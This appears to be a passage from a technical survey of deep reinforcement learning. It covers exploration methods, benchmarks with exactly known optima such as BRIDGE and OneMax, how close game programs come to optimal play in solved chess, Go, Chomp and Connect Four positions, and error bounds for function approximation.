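
### Speed against certainty

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, extended the result to any number of actions, assuming that all rewards are positive and the learner uses no baseline. Under these conditions, the sampled natural gradient has a positive probability of converging to any given action, including the worst. The same is true of dividing the gradient by its length, another method that is fast with exact gradients. The plain softmax policy gradient, which is slower than both with exact gradients, still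 reaches the optimum with sampled ones.

To explain the difference, the paper introduces the committal rate. Suppose the learner draws the same action a at every update. The committal rate of a is the largest exponent k for which the total probability of the other actions shrinks at least as fast as 1/tᵏ after t updates. If the rate for some suboptimal action is above 1, the learner may stop trying the other actions too soon. The plain gradient has a rate of exactly 1, while the natural gradient's is infinite.

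This creates a trade-off between speed and certainty for algorithms that have no outside information about which action is best. An algorithm can be certain to reach the optimum only if its gap shrinks no faster than 1/t. If it converges faster, it has some chance of converging to the wrong action.

Mei and colleagues argue that this is why results in deep reinforcement learning vary so much with the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the random draws. Many practical methods, including PPO, resemble the natural gradient. If the explanation is right, running several seeds and keeping the best is a sensible remedy. If each run independently has a 22% chance of failing, five runs will all fail only about once in 2,000 attempts. The explanation is plausible, but their proofs assume noiseless rewards and do not cover PPO's clipping.

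A better baseline can also help. In the two-action task, any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 makes every update favour the better action, because the worse action's reward is now below the baseline and drawing it lowers its probability. This is harder to arrange with three actions. Chung and colleagues constructed an example in which the baseline that minimises noise can still lead to the second-best action, because the baseline sometimes falls below that action's reward. Another baseline gave noisier updates but always led to the best action.

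Practitioners usually use the value of the state as the baseline. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proved that the sampled natural gradient using this baseline converges to the optimum, with a gap that shrinks as 1/t. The baseline works by making the updates less aggressive, though they can still be arbitrarily noisy.

Another remedy is to sample from a different policy that keeps trying every action, and correct the updates for the difference. Chung and colleagues proved that this works for any bounded baseline in a one-state task, provided the lowest probability of any action shrinks more slowly than 1/√t. With many states, however, trying every action now and then is not enough, because an agent that picks a random action 10% of the time will still rarely take a long series of unusual actions.

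Another experiment used a grid of four rooms, where the agent started in one corner and the best goal, worth 1, was in the furthest room. The two rooms in between contained goals worth 0.6 and 0.3. With a low baseline, the policy quickly became almost deterministic and sometimes reached no goal. Higher baselines kept the policy random for longer and gave better returns, but it still did not reach the optimum.

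### Optimism and regret

Directed exploration sends the agent to the states and actions it has the least information about. Its main principle is "optimism in the face of uncertainty". The agent keeps a confidence interval around each value estimate and acts as if the true value were near the top.

Suppose the learner adds a bonus of 1/√n to the estimate for an action it has tried n times. Action A has an average reward of 0.6 after 100 tries, and action B has an average of 0.5 after four. Their optimistic values are 0.7 and 1.0, so the learner chooses B. If B's average stays at 0.5, the learner goes back to A after B's 25th try. If B is better than A, the learner finds this out in few tries. In a task with many states, the optimistic values also spread backwards through the Q-function, so the learner will pass through many states to reach an action it has not tried.

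Algorithms of this kind have sublinear bounds on cumulative regret, so their average shortfall per episode tends to zero. If regret grows as the square root of the number of episodes, running 100 times as many episodes cuts the average shortfall to a tenth. Unlike the theorem about Q-learning, such a bound limits how much the agent loses while learning. But the bounds for tabular problems grow with the number of states, and they usually assume that the agent returns to a starting state after each episode.

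Learning from a single uninterrupted stream of experience is harder. According to *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* (Ju and Lan, 2025), earlier analyses assumed that the learner would explore enough, or depended on quantities that could be arbitrarily large and were unknown in advance. The paper's method doesn't need these quantities as inputs. The number of samples it needs grows as 1/ε², where ε is the target gap, so halving the gap takes four times as many samples. With a policy gradient method that simply adds random actions, the number grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving the gap takes 16 times as many.

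The result covers only the tabular case and linear function approximation, in which the value estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features. It also assumes that some optimal policy explores sufficiently, which may not hold in a task like the lock, where the best behaviour follows a single path. The tabular bound includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ)⁵, which is 10 billion at a discount factor of 0.99.

Optimism is hard to use with large neural networks because it requires a measure of each estimate's uncertainty. With a table, the algorithm can get this by counting visits. An Atari agent typically receives four greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, and most of these images are new in some detail, so counting exact repeats is nearly useless. The algorithm needs a way to group images that are similar enough to count as the same situation, and a network gives no reliable confidence interval for situations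 that were not in its training data.

Instead of theoretically sound exploration methods, practitioners use heuristics, such as training several networks and treating their disagreement as uncertainty, or rewarding novelty. AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's board game programs, did use optimistic bonuses, but within a tree search over possible moves. In their survey, Vernade and colleagues find "little, if any, work" that connects the theoretically sound principles with the heuristics.

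### Montezuma's Revenge

The standard test of these heuristics has been *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player moves through chambers, collecting keys and avoiding traps and enemies. The original DQN scored zero. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) reports that random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps.

Reaching the first key takes about 70 correct decisions, according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026). Many different sequences reach the key, so the game is far from the theoretical worst case, in which only one sequence works and random play, with 18 actions to choose from each time, would succeed about once in 10⁸⁸ attempts. Ordinary exploration still fails. Laidlaw and colleagues introduced the effective horizon, a measure of how far ahead a learner must search (not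 the quantity 1/(1 − γ), which has the same name), to try to capture such differences in difficulty between tasks.

Novelty bonuses brought the first substantial progress without demonstrations. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method called RND, which uses two neural networks. The first has random parameters that never change, and the second learns to predict the first network's output on the screens the agent has seen. The prediction error is large on unfamiliar screens and shrinks with repeated visits, so the algorithm adds it to the reward as a bonus. RND was the first method to beat the average human score without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state, and it occasionally completed the first level.

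A novelty bonus changes whenever the agent learns something, so the agent has to optimize its policy for a reward that keeps shifting. The bonus can also stay high for screens that are inherently unpredictable, such as television static, and the agent may get stuck watching them.

*Go-Explore* (2019) introduced an algorithm that keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, resets the game to one of them, and explores from there. In the lock task, an agent that can restart from the furthest position it has reached would need about four random tries for each of the ten positions, or about 40 in total, instead of about a million. A second phase then trains a policy that can play from the normal start.

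The mean score was 43,763 without game-specific information and 666,474 with it. A later version in *First return, then explore* (2020) also used game-specific information and averaged 1,731,645, about 150 times the previous best.

In the second phase, the algorithm starts training near the end of a successful episode and moves the starting point backwards as the policy improves. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* had used the same idea with a human demonstration. It works because the agent practises the later decisions first and the reward is never far away, which is also why starting half the episodes at the second step fixed the two-step task.

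### Hard exploration in 2025 and 2026

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that most methods based on novelty or curiosity still fail to score at all in the game. RND needed 50 million steps to make meaningful progress, while the paper's own method, which rewards learning progress, needed 20 million. The paper's reimplementation of NGU, another well-known novelty method, scored nothing in 50 million steps.

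*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) reports the highest recent scores without game-specific information. Its algorithm, GowU, trains no policy during exploration. Instead, it runs many copies of the game in parallel, and each copy mostly repeats one random action for a few steps at a time. When a copy loses a life, GowU resets it to the state of the surviving copy with the highest score. Ties, which are common when rewards are sparse, go to the copy in the most novel state, as measured by RND. Removing the novelty criterion made exploration fail.

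They compare the final policies with those of earlier methods on three games. MEME and BYOL-Hindsight, like RND, add an exploration bonus to the reward.

| Method | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Pitfall!* | *Venture* | Resets to saved states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 8,152 | −3 | 1,859 | No |
| MEME | 9,429 | 7,821 | 2,583 | No |
| BYOL-Hindsight (approximate) | 14,517 | 16,211 | 2,328 | No |
| Go-Explore, no game-specific information | 43,791 | 6,945 | 2,281 | Yes |
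| GowU | 196,312 | 101,972 | 6,436 | Yes |

GowU's advantage depends on resetting the simulator, and a physical robot can rarely be reset this way. The researchers also made some choices specific to the games. In *Pitfall!*, for example, they switched off the timer during exploration and treated any loss of points as a failure.

The trajectories that GowU found in *Montezuma's Revenge* had a mean score of 98,249. PPO then trained policies from starting states along those trajectories, and the policies scored twice as high. An ordinary policy gradient method can therefore play the game well once it has the right starting states, which suggests that much of the earlier gap was due to a lack of data. Good episodes were not enough by themselves, however, and the PPO training used far more computation time in the game than the exploration did.

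Even a score of 196,312 is probably far from optimal. If the scoring conditions are comparable, the policies with game-specific information show that the optimum is at least 1.7 million.

Without resets, progress is much slower. Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, learns from a single stream of play and explores with options, which are skills that last for many steps, such as crossing a room or climbing down a ladder. The agent learns them without the game's reward, by practising movement between parts of the game that are far apart in time. In *Private Eye*, where reaching an important item takes about 600 correct decisions, one option learned to get there within the first 6% of training. Language models usually get their useful starting behaviour from pretraining instead.

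Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on ten Atari games chosen for their difficulty. Its median score was 0.69 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. In a shorter experiment, removing options cut the median by a factor of 2.5, so options accounted for much of Wayfarer's performance. But all the agents they compared struggled on these games, including DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and collects experience from several copies of the game at once. In *Pitfall!*, Wayfarer learned to cross a deadly puddle and leap over holes, but none of the agents achieved a positive return.

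## How often does deep reinforcement learning reach a known optimum?

Nobody knows the highest possible average score in *Montezuma's Revenge*, so researchers can use scores in that game to compare methods but not to measure how far each one is from optimal. To measure this optimality gap, they need a task that a computer can solve exactly but that is complex enough to train a neural network on. Few tasks meet both conditions, but enough do to give a rough success rate for some standard algorithms.

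### 155 tasks with exact solutions

Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 deterministic MDPs taken from popular benchmarks. Of these, 67 come from Atari games, 55 are levels from Procgen (a set of video games with computer-generated levels) and 33 are gridworlds from the MiniGrid collection. For each MDP, a program visited every reachable state and recorded where each action led and what reward it gave, which is enough information to calculate the optimal return exactly. The smallest MDPs have tens of states and the largest have tens of millions. Episodes last 10 to 200 steps because the researchers had to cut some games short to keep the number of states manageable.

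They then trained PPO and DQN on every MDP for 5 million steps. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 of the 155 MDPs (61%), and DQN found one in 117 (75%). In 36 MDPs, neither algorithm found one.

The test counted a policy that earned 99% of the optimal return as a failure, so these figures measure how often the algorithms found an exactly optimal policy. The share of near-optimal policies is at least as high, but the counts do not show how much higher.

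Laidlaw and colleagues also found a property that separates most of the successes from most of the failures. An MDP has this property if it is optimal to always take the action with the highest Q-value under the policy that chooses every action with equal probability. 104 of the 155 MDPs have it.

| Is it optimal to act greedily on the random policy's Q-function? | PPO finds an optimal policy | PPO fails |
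|---|---|---|
| Yes (104 MDPs) | 80 | 24 |
| No (51 MDPs) | 15 | 36 |

PPO solved 77% of the MDPs in which the action with the highest Q-value under random play is optimal, and 29% of the others. Random play is usually terrible, but its Q-values can still rank the best action first even if they are all far too low. For example, if one corridor leads to a room with treasure and another to an empty room, a random walker will rarely find the treasure, but will find it more often after taking the first corridor.

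The property fails when random play is likely to miss the reward that a good action makes possible. In the deceptive version of the left/right task, for example, the random policy's Q-function assigns a value of 1 to left and only 0.18 to right, so it ranks the wrong action first.

### The GORP algorithm

This property suggests a very simple learning algorithm, which the researchers call Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). It builds a plan one action at a time and has two settings, k and m. To choose the action for step i, it does the following:

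1. List every possible sequence of k actions.
2. For each sequence, run m episodes. Each episode repeats the actions already chosen for steps 1 to i − 1, then follows the sequence, then acts at random until the end.
3. Average the m returns for each sequence.
4. Find the sequence with the highest average, add its first action to the plan, and move on to step i + 1.

With k = 1, GORP estimates the random policy's Q-values and acts greedily on them. A larger k lets it solve tasks where those Q-values are misleading. In the deceptive task, a sequence that starts with k moves to the right has an expected value of 5.9 × (1/2)^(6 − k) if the remaining moves are random. That value is 0.74 for k = 3 and 1.48 for k = 4, so GORP has to look four actions ahead before going right has a higher estimated value than the 1 available on the left.

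GORP has no neural network, and all it keeps from each round is one more fixed action. Yet it found an optimal policy in fewer steps than DQN in more than half of the BRIDGE MDPs. Acting greedily on the random policy's Q-values would have been enough in most of the MDPs where PPO succeeded, and a few steps of lookahead would have been enough in the other 15.

### From GORP to the effective horizon

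The number of steps GORP needs is easy to count. If the task lasts T steps and offers A actions, there are T rounds. Each round tries Aᵏ sequences, with m episodes of T steps for each, so the total is

T × Aᵏ × m × T = T² × A^(k + log_A m)

The exponent k + log_A m corresponds to T in the worst case, where the number of steps grows as Aᵀ. Laidlaw and colleagues define the effective horizon H as the smallest value of this exponent for which GORP has at least a 50% chance of finding an optimal policy.

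Suppose an agent takes a quiz with ten questions and four possible answers to each, and at the end learns only how many answers were right. A correct first answer raises the expected score by 1, whatever the agent does later. Guessing at the other nine questions adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.3, so averaging 64 episodes per answer is more than enough to identify the correct one. With k = 1 and m = 64, the exponent is 1 + log₄64 = 4, and GORP needs 25,600 steps.

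Now suppose the quiz gives a reward only if all ten answers are right. The correct first answer still has the highest Q-value under the random policy, but that value is 1/4⁹, or about one in 262,000. GORP has to run well over 100,000 episodes per answer to have an even chance of seeing a success, which puts the effective horizon just below 10. Both quizzes have the same number of possible answer sheets and withhold the reward until the end, but only the first rewards partly correct answer sheets. The lack of partial credit may explain some of the 24 MDPs where the random policy's Q-values rank the actions correctly but PPO still failed.

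Real games fall between these extremes. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game *Freeway*, which has three actions, the researchers calculate that H is at most 10.2. The worst case for a task of that length is about 10²⁵ steps, while the effective horizon gives a bound of about 180 million. PPO and DQN both needed fewer than 1.5 million steps, so even the better bound is over 100 times too high.

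Across the dataset, the effective horizon ranked the MDPs by difficulty fairly well. The rank correlation between its bound and the number of steps PPO needed was 0.81, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case bound and 0.26 for a bound based on optimistic exploration. For DQN the correlation was 0.74. With a single cut-off, the bound correctly predicts for 86% of the MDPs whether PPO will succeed, while always predicting success would be right for 61%. The 86% is somewhat inflated, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the cut-off that worked best on the same data.

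The effective horizon measures how hard a task is for a learner that explores at random. The combination lock, for example, has an effective horizon of almost 10, even though R-MAX can solve it quickly. PPO and DQN explore more or less at random, which is probably why the measure works for them.

### Shaped rewards and better starting policies

In reward shaping, engineers add small rewards for progress, usually without changing the optimal policy. Effective horizon theory predicts that this will help if it makes good actions stand out under random play. For example, shaping could turn the all-or-nothing quiz into the first quiz, reducing H from almost 10 to 4 or less.

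To test this, the researchers made 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid tasks. The correlation between the change in training time predicted by the effective horizon and the actual change was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. A competing measure, which ignores rewards beyond a fixed number of steps, had correlations of 0.20 for PPO and 0.70 for DQN. The effective horizon was less useful for predicting the size of the change. Its predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN, while predicting no change would have been off by factors of 1.3 and 1.9.

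Starting from a pretrained policy is another way to speed up learning. To calculate its effect, one replaces the random actions in GORP's episodes with actions from the pretrained policy. In the all-or-nothing quiz, a starting policy that answers each question correctly 90% of the time gets the last nine right in 39% of episodes, so GORP needs only a few episodes per answer. But a starting policy that almost never gives one of the correct answers could be worse than guessing. In 82 of the MDPs, Laidlaw and colleagues started PPO from policies pretrained on human play or on similar tasks. They report that the effective horizon accurately predicted the changes in training time.

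### Short games without randomness

The success rates of 61% and 75% are for short, deterministic tasks, and may not hold elsewhere. Agents may do worse on full Atari games, which last for thousands of steps and so give them many more chances to fall short of the optimum. But they may also do better with more training, since 5 million steps is little for Atari.

Determinism matters because an agent can solve a deterministic task by memorising one sequence of actions, without ever having to decide what to do in a situation it hasn't seen. The effective horizon also leaves out generalisation, and calculating it requires the full table of states, which is not available for most tasks of interest. But on seven full-length, deterministic Atari games, GORP beat both PPO and DQN in two games and at least one of them in three others.

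Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, repeated the experiment with "sticky actions". At every step there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out its new one. A memorised sequence of actions no longer works, because the agent has to respond to what happens.

They also adapted GORP to this setting. The resulting algorithm, SQIRL, still explores at random, but it trains a neural network to predict the return from each state and action instead of averaging the returns from a single state. To look more than one step ahead, it retrains the network to predict the immediate reward plus the highest predicted value in the next state. It then fixes the policy for that step and moves to the next.

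| Algorithm | Deterministic MDPs solved (of 155) | Sticky-action MDPs solved (of 155) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95 | 96 |
| DQN | 117 | 76 |
| SQIRL | – | 69 |
| GORP | – | 26 |

PPO did about as well as before, but DQN solved 41 fewer tasks. An algorithm counted as successful if its average return over 100 test episodes reached the optimum at any of up to 500 checks during training. When outcomes are random, a slightly suboptimal policy can pass such a test by luck, so some of the successful policies may be only near-optimal.

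SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of the tasks that both failed. The number of steps it needed had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the number PPO needed, compared with 0.48 between PPO and DQN. This supports the idea that deep reinforcement learning succeeds mostly on tasks where random play already reveals which actions are good. The comparison slightly favors SQIRL, because Laidlaw and colleagues searched for the best settings of k and m in each environment but tuned PPO and DQN only slightly.

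### A small task that PPO fails

The size of the gap is easier to see in OneMax, a standard test problem for search algorithms. The algorithm has to find a hidden string of n zeros and ones, and each guess reveals only how many of the bits are right.

The search algorithm in this case starts each round with its best guess so far. It makes λ altered copies, combines the best copy with the original in λ ways, and keeps the best result if it is at least as good as the original. Each round uses about 2λ guesses. Small values of λ work best early on, when most changes have a good chance of helping, and larger values work better when only a few bits are still wrong. A reinforcement learning agent is given the number of correct bits and chooses λ for each round from 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its reward is the improvement in the round minus the number of guesses used.

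Theorists have derived a good formula for this choice, λ = √(n/(n − f)), where f is the number of correct bits. Earlier numerical work found a near-optimal policy that needs about 10% fewer guesses than the formula. The task is tiny by the standards of deep reinforcement learning. With 100 bits there are 101 states and seven actions, so a table with 707 entries could hold the whole Q-function.

In *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a double deep Q-network (DDQN) on this task. DDQN is a version of DQN that uses two copies of the network to avoid overestimating Q-values. It did well on 50 bits but fell far behind the formula on larger problems. A longer study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025), added PPO and tried many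 remedies. The table, calculated from the average runtimes in that study, shows how many more guesses each policy needed than the near-optimal one.

| Policy | 50 bits | 100 bits | 200 bits | 300 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula from theory | 11% | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| DDQN, plain reward | 10% | 21% | 26% | 50% |
| DDQN, constant subtracted from reward | 0% | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| DDQN, no discounting | 0% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
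| PPO, plain reward | 12% | 26% | 39% | 48% |
| PPO, scaled reward and no discounting | 2% | 12% | 22% | 42% |

These figures are for the best policies found at any time during training. The final policies were often worse, because both algorithms tended to stagnate. On 100 bits, DDQN found good policies early and then lost them. When the researchers divided the reward by the number of bits, 29% of the policies they tested during training were about as good as the formula, but only 9% of those from the last quarter were. The agent usually got stuck on λ = 1 in almost every state, which needs the least computation in any single round but makes the search slow towards the end.

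PPO with the plain reward improved for about 40,000 steps and then also settled on a poor policy. An entropy bonus prevented this, but PPO's performance fluctuated and had not converged even after 2 million steps. An automated search for better PPO settings, which took about a week, made training steadier but did not improve the policies on 100 bits or more.

### What helped on OneMax

Nguyen and colleagues raised the share of random actions DDQN took from 20% to as much as 50%, but this had little effect, and the policies still got worse during training.

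Subtracting a constant from every reward worked much better. This makes the network's initial estimates too high, so the agent overestimates the value of actions it has not tried. On 100 bits, subtracting 3 reduced the gap to 2%, while adding 3 increased it to 28%. The best constant depended on problem size, so the researchers devised a formula that sets it from the rewards seen in the first 10,000 steps.

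But better exploration may not be the whole explanation. A constant penalty per round also changes the task, because some policies need more rounds than others. With the plain reward, the penalty for a round is about 16 with λ = 8 and about 2 with λ = 1. Adding 3 to every round would make these 19 and 5, reducing the ratio between them from eight to less than four. This pushes the agent away from λ = 1 even if it explores no more than before. The experiments do not separate the two effects.

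Removing the discount also helped DDQN. A good policy takes about 150 rounds on 100 bits, and at the usual discount factor of 0.99 a reward 150 rounds away has only 22% of its full weight. So some of the apparent failure to optimise was a mismatch between the discounted objective and the total runtime the researchers measured. PPO benefited less. The researchers think it struggled because its returns varied much more from episode to episode without discounting. They did not report trying the subtracted constant with PPO, so it is unclear whether that would have helped.

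Even the best version of DDQN did worse as the problems grew. With 2,000 bits and three times as much training, its gap was about 9%, close to the formula's 10%. A conventional tuning program that had far more data came within 5%.

### Chess endgames

In a two-player game, an agent's return depends on its opponent, so "optimal" needs a different definition. An optimal player never makes a move that worsens the result it can guarantee against any opponent, such as turning a winning position into a draw or a drawn one into a loss. Being superhuman is a weaker condition, since a program only has to make fewer or less serious mistakes than people do.

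The strongest deep reinforcement learning programs for games follow AlphaZero's design. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move (the policy) and an estimate of the result (the value). A tree search uses both to explore possible continuations and choose a move. The program plays against itself, and training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the results of the games. The network can also play without the search, so its mistakes with and without search have to be counted separately.

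Computers have solved all chess positions with up to seven pieces and stored the results in tablebases. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, used them to check Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They tested all the positions in six types of four-piece endgame where a wrong move could change the result, 20.6 million in total. They compared a strong network with a weak one from early in training. Adding up the mistakes across the six endgames gives these totals:

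| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with a 400-simulation search |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,061,880 (10%) | 171,936 (0.8%) |
| Strong | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.0035%) |

With search, the strong network played very close to optimally. It made about one mistake in 29,000 positions, and none in three-piece endgames. Training reduced the raw network's mistakes by a factor of 43, and search reduced the strong network's by another factor of 67.

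Haque and colleagues found that the strong raw network's error rate was higher for types of position that were rarer in the tablebase. In endgames with a queen against a rook, only 3.4% of the positions were draws, and the network made mistakes in about 2% of those, compared with 0.15% of the winning positions. It also made more mistakes in positions that took an unusual number of moves to decide. A natural explanation is that the network had seen few examples of these positions in training, but Haque and colleagues did not check how often they came up in self-play.

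Search occasionally made the choice of move worse. In one position, the raw network ranked a winning pawn move first, but searches of up to 1,600 simulations chose a king move that only drew, because the network's value estimate was slightly higher after that move. The search needed 2,700 simulations to find the win again.

Four-piece endgames are also among the simplest positions in chess. Haque's 2021 thesis, also called *On the Road to Perfection*, extended the tests to five pieces. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) reports that some five-piece endgames are far too hard for even the strongest available network with deep search.

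### Go endgames

Husna and Müller made a similar comparison in the board game Go, using KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Nobody can solve a typical Go position exactly, but late in the game the board sometimes divides into regions that do not affect each other, and a specialised solver can then work out the best move. Their hardest test was 22 endgame problems from a mathematics book, each of which White can win by half a point with perfect play.

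The raw network found a winning move in 58% of these problems, and a small search of 100 positions raised this to 74%. On 126 easier positions, from later stages of similar endgames, the raw network scored 94% and the search 98%. With a search of 500 positions, KataGo kept the win in 91% of the complete endgames it played against the solver from winning positions in the easier set.

Unlike in chess, searching further did not reliably help. The strong network's success rate rose at first but then fell as the search grew towards 102,400 positions. In one problem with a single winning move, almost all of a very large search went into a losing move. The network gave similar estimates for winning and losing moves, so those estimates did little to guide the search. Half-point differences rarely matter in ordinary games, and training on wins and losses does little to teach a program about them.

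### Games that depend on exact calculation

Other games have simple rules for perfect play that are hard for networks to learn. In Nim, players take turns to remove any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The player to move is losing if, when the heap sizes are written in binary, every column has an even number of ones. Heaps of 3, 5 and 6 are 011, 101 and 110, so every column has two ones and the player to move is losing. If the last heap has 7 counters instead, the player to move can win by taking one counter from it.

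Changing one counter can therefore reverse the result, and knowing all the heaps but one is usually no help. Networks usually generalise by treating similar positions alike, which is the wrong approach here. Zhou and Riis (2022) argue in *Impartial Games* that this kind of calculation is a serious challenge for AlphaZero-style programs. They also show chess positions where Leela Chess Zero has trouble finding the winning move because that move depends on whether some number is odd or even.

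Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, tested AlphaZero's training method on Chomp, a game played on a grid of squares. Players take turns choosing a square and removing it along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top-left square loses. Square boards have a simple winning strategy based on symmetry, and the method found perfect play on them in the games they recorded. It did much worse on rectangular boards. With search, it chose an optimal move 61% of the time on a 9 × 10 board and 47% on a 10 × 11 board. The first move was wrong in all 60 recorded games on each board.

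They also trained a player for Connect Four, which computers have solved. Its moves matched the solver's 79% of the time, but every one of its 60 games included at least one mismatch. The solver ranks faster wins above slower ones, so some of the mismatched moves may still have been winning, but others turned won positions into draws or losses.

When Kong and colleagues added the solver's moves to the training signal, the Chomp player made no mistakes in 60 games on the 10 × 11 board. The network could therefore represent perfect play at least in the positions that came up in those games, so the representation shortfall there was small, and most of the gap came from the self-play data or from how the network learned from them. On randomly chosen positions, the improved player was right 83% of the time. In Connect Four, the same change raised agreement with the solver only to 85%.

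### Superhuman programs that lose

Tests on solved positions cannot show how a program would do against an opponent that looks for its weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues built such opponents by training adversarial policies, which are trained only to beat one particular opponent. Husna and Müller report that these policies won over 99% of their games against KataGo without search and over 97% against KataGo with some search.

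Those results put a lower limit on how far KataGo is from perfect play. In Go, White normally gets extra points that include a half point, so games cannot be drawn and one colour must have a winning strategy. An optimal player that takes each colour equally often would therefore win at least half its games against any opponent. KataGo won fewer than 3% of these games even with search, so if the colours were evenly split, its win rate was at least 47 percentage points below what perfect play guarantees.

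Self-play makes this kind of weakness possible because the program trains mostly on positions that arise from its own style of play. It can become very good at those positions and still play poorly in others that a different opponent could reach. Its win rate against people or earlier versions of itself would not reveal the problem, because those opponents don't steer the game into the positions it plays poorly. This is the same coverage problem as in the convergence theorems, except that an opponent can deliberately choose the states where the policy is worst.

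## What is lost when a function approximator replaces the table?

The proofs that tabular methods reach an optimal policy depend on every state having its own entries in the table. A neural network shares parameters across states to generalise, so these proofs no longer apply. The network may be unable to represent a good policy, or the learning rule may fail to find one that the network can represent.

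For a simple case of inadequate representation, suppose an agent's inputs are identical in two rooms. Going left earns a reward of 1 in one room, going right earns 1 in the other, and episodes start in each room equally often. With a table that has a separate entry for each room, the agent could earn 1 every time. With identical inputs, it has to behave the same way in both rooms, so any policy earns 0.5 on average, and neither more data nor better optimisation will help.

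### The classical error bound

Suppose policy iteration has to use a network's estimates instead of exact values, and that their error is at most ε in every state and in every round. Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, give the classical bound on the optimality gap after many rounds:

gap ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ)²

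At a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of 0.01, the bound is 198. (Agarwal and colleagues leave out the constant 2γ, so their version gave 100 for the same numbers.) If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so even the worst policy satisfies the bound. To guarantee a gap of at most 10, the error would have to be about 0.0005, on values that can be as high as 100.

The bound is large because errors accumulate both over time steps and over rounds of the algorithm. The network may overestimate the value of the state that one action leads to and underestimate the value of the state that another leads to, so the algorithm can choose an action that is worse by 2γε, or 0.0198. If the new policy repeats this mistake at every step, the discounted loss is 1.98. The next round starts from this flawed policy, keeps up to 99% of its loss and can add another 1.98. Over many rounds,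 the loss can approach 198.

Scherrer and Lesner describe a task in which this happens. The states are numbered from 1 upward. In every state except the first, the agent can move down one state without penalty or stay and receive one, so it should always move. Errors of 0.01 in two states can make the algorithm stay in state 2, where the penalty is 0.0198 per step. In the next round, errors in two other states can make it stay in state 3, where the penalty is about 0.039. In later rounds the penalty approaches 1.98 per step, which adds up to 198 for a policy that stays forever. These penalties fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so the example does not contradict the limit of 100.

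Lowering the bound in general therefore requires changing the algorithm rather than analysing the same one better. Scherrer and Lesner keep every policy produced so far and cycle through them, using the newest for the first step, the one before it for the second, and so on. This reduces the bound to 2γε/(1 − γ), or 1.98 in the example, but the learner has to store all the policies.

### Average errors and coverage

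A limit on the error in every state is a demanding assumption. Training a network keeps its average error low on the training data, but the error can still be large in states that are rare there. *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007) gives a bound that uses the average error instead. In its simplest form, this bound replaces ε with the average error times a concentration coefficient C, which measures how much more often some policy could visit a state than that state appears in the training data. If a state makes up 0.01% of the data and some policy could spend 10% of its time there, C is at least about 1,000. According to *Policy Search* (2013), the guarantees for this family of algorithms combine an error term, a concentration coefficient and the square of 1/(1 − γ).

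C can be huge because of states that only bad policies visit. Conservative policy iteration avoids this problem by mixing only a small share of each new policy into the old one. *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) shows that the method's guarantee depends only on how well the data cover the states that an optimal policy visits, and the coefficient that measures this can be finite even when C is infinite. But the method is slower, because its number of rounds grows as 1/ε². Dividing the error ε by ten takes 100 times as many rounds, whereas ordinary policy iteration needs only a fixed number of extra rounds.

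The bound of Agarwal and colleagues for the natural policy gradient also uses an average error. With unlimited data and updates, and ignoring constants, the gap is at most

√(D × average squared error/(1 − γ)³)

where D is the mismatch coefficient from the convergence theorems. If D is 10 and the typical error is 0.01, this gives about 32 at a discount factor of 0.99. That is at least below 100, but it still allows the policy to lose about a third of the highest possible return.

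All these bounds can be far too pessimistic, because a greedy policy only needs the best action to have the highest estimate. In the left/right task, the true values are 1 and 5.9. Estimates of 100 and 200 are wrong by up to 194 but still lead to the optimal action, while estimates of 3.5 and 3.4 are wrong by only 2.5 and lead to the wrong one. Researchers also rarely know how large the approximation error is. A more direct test is to train the network on optimal behaviour, as in the Chomp experiment, and see whether the network can reproduce that behaviour.

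### How estimates can diverge

The learning rule can fail even when the network can represent the correct values exactly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997). One state leads to a second, and every reward is zero. The value function has a single parameter w, and it estimates the first state's value as w and the second's as 2w. Both estimates are correct when w is 0.

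Suppose the learner updates only the first state. Its target is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the second state, which is 0 + γ × 2w. With a learning rate of α, the update is

w ← w + α(2γw − w) = w × (1 + α(2γ − 1))

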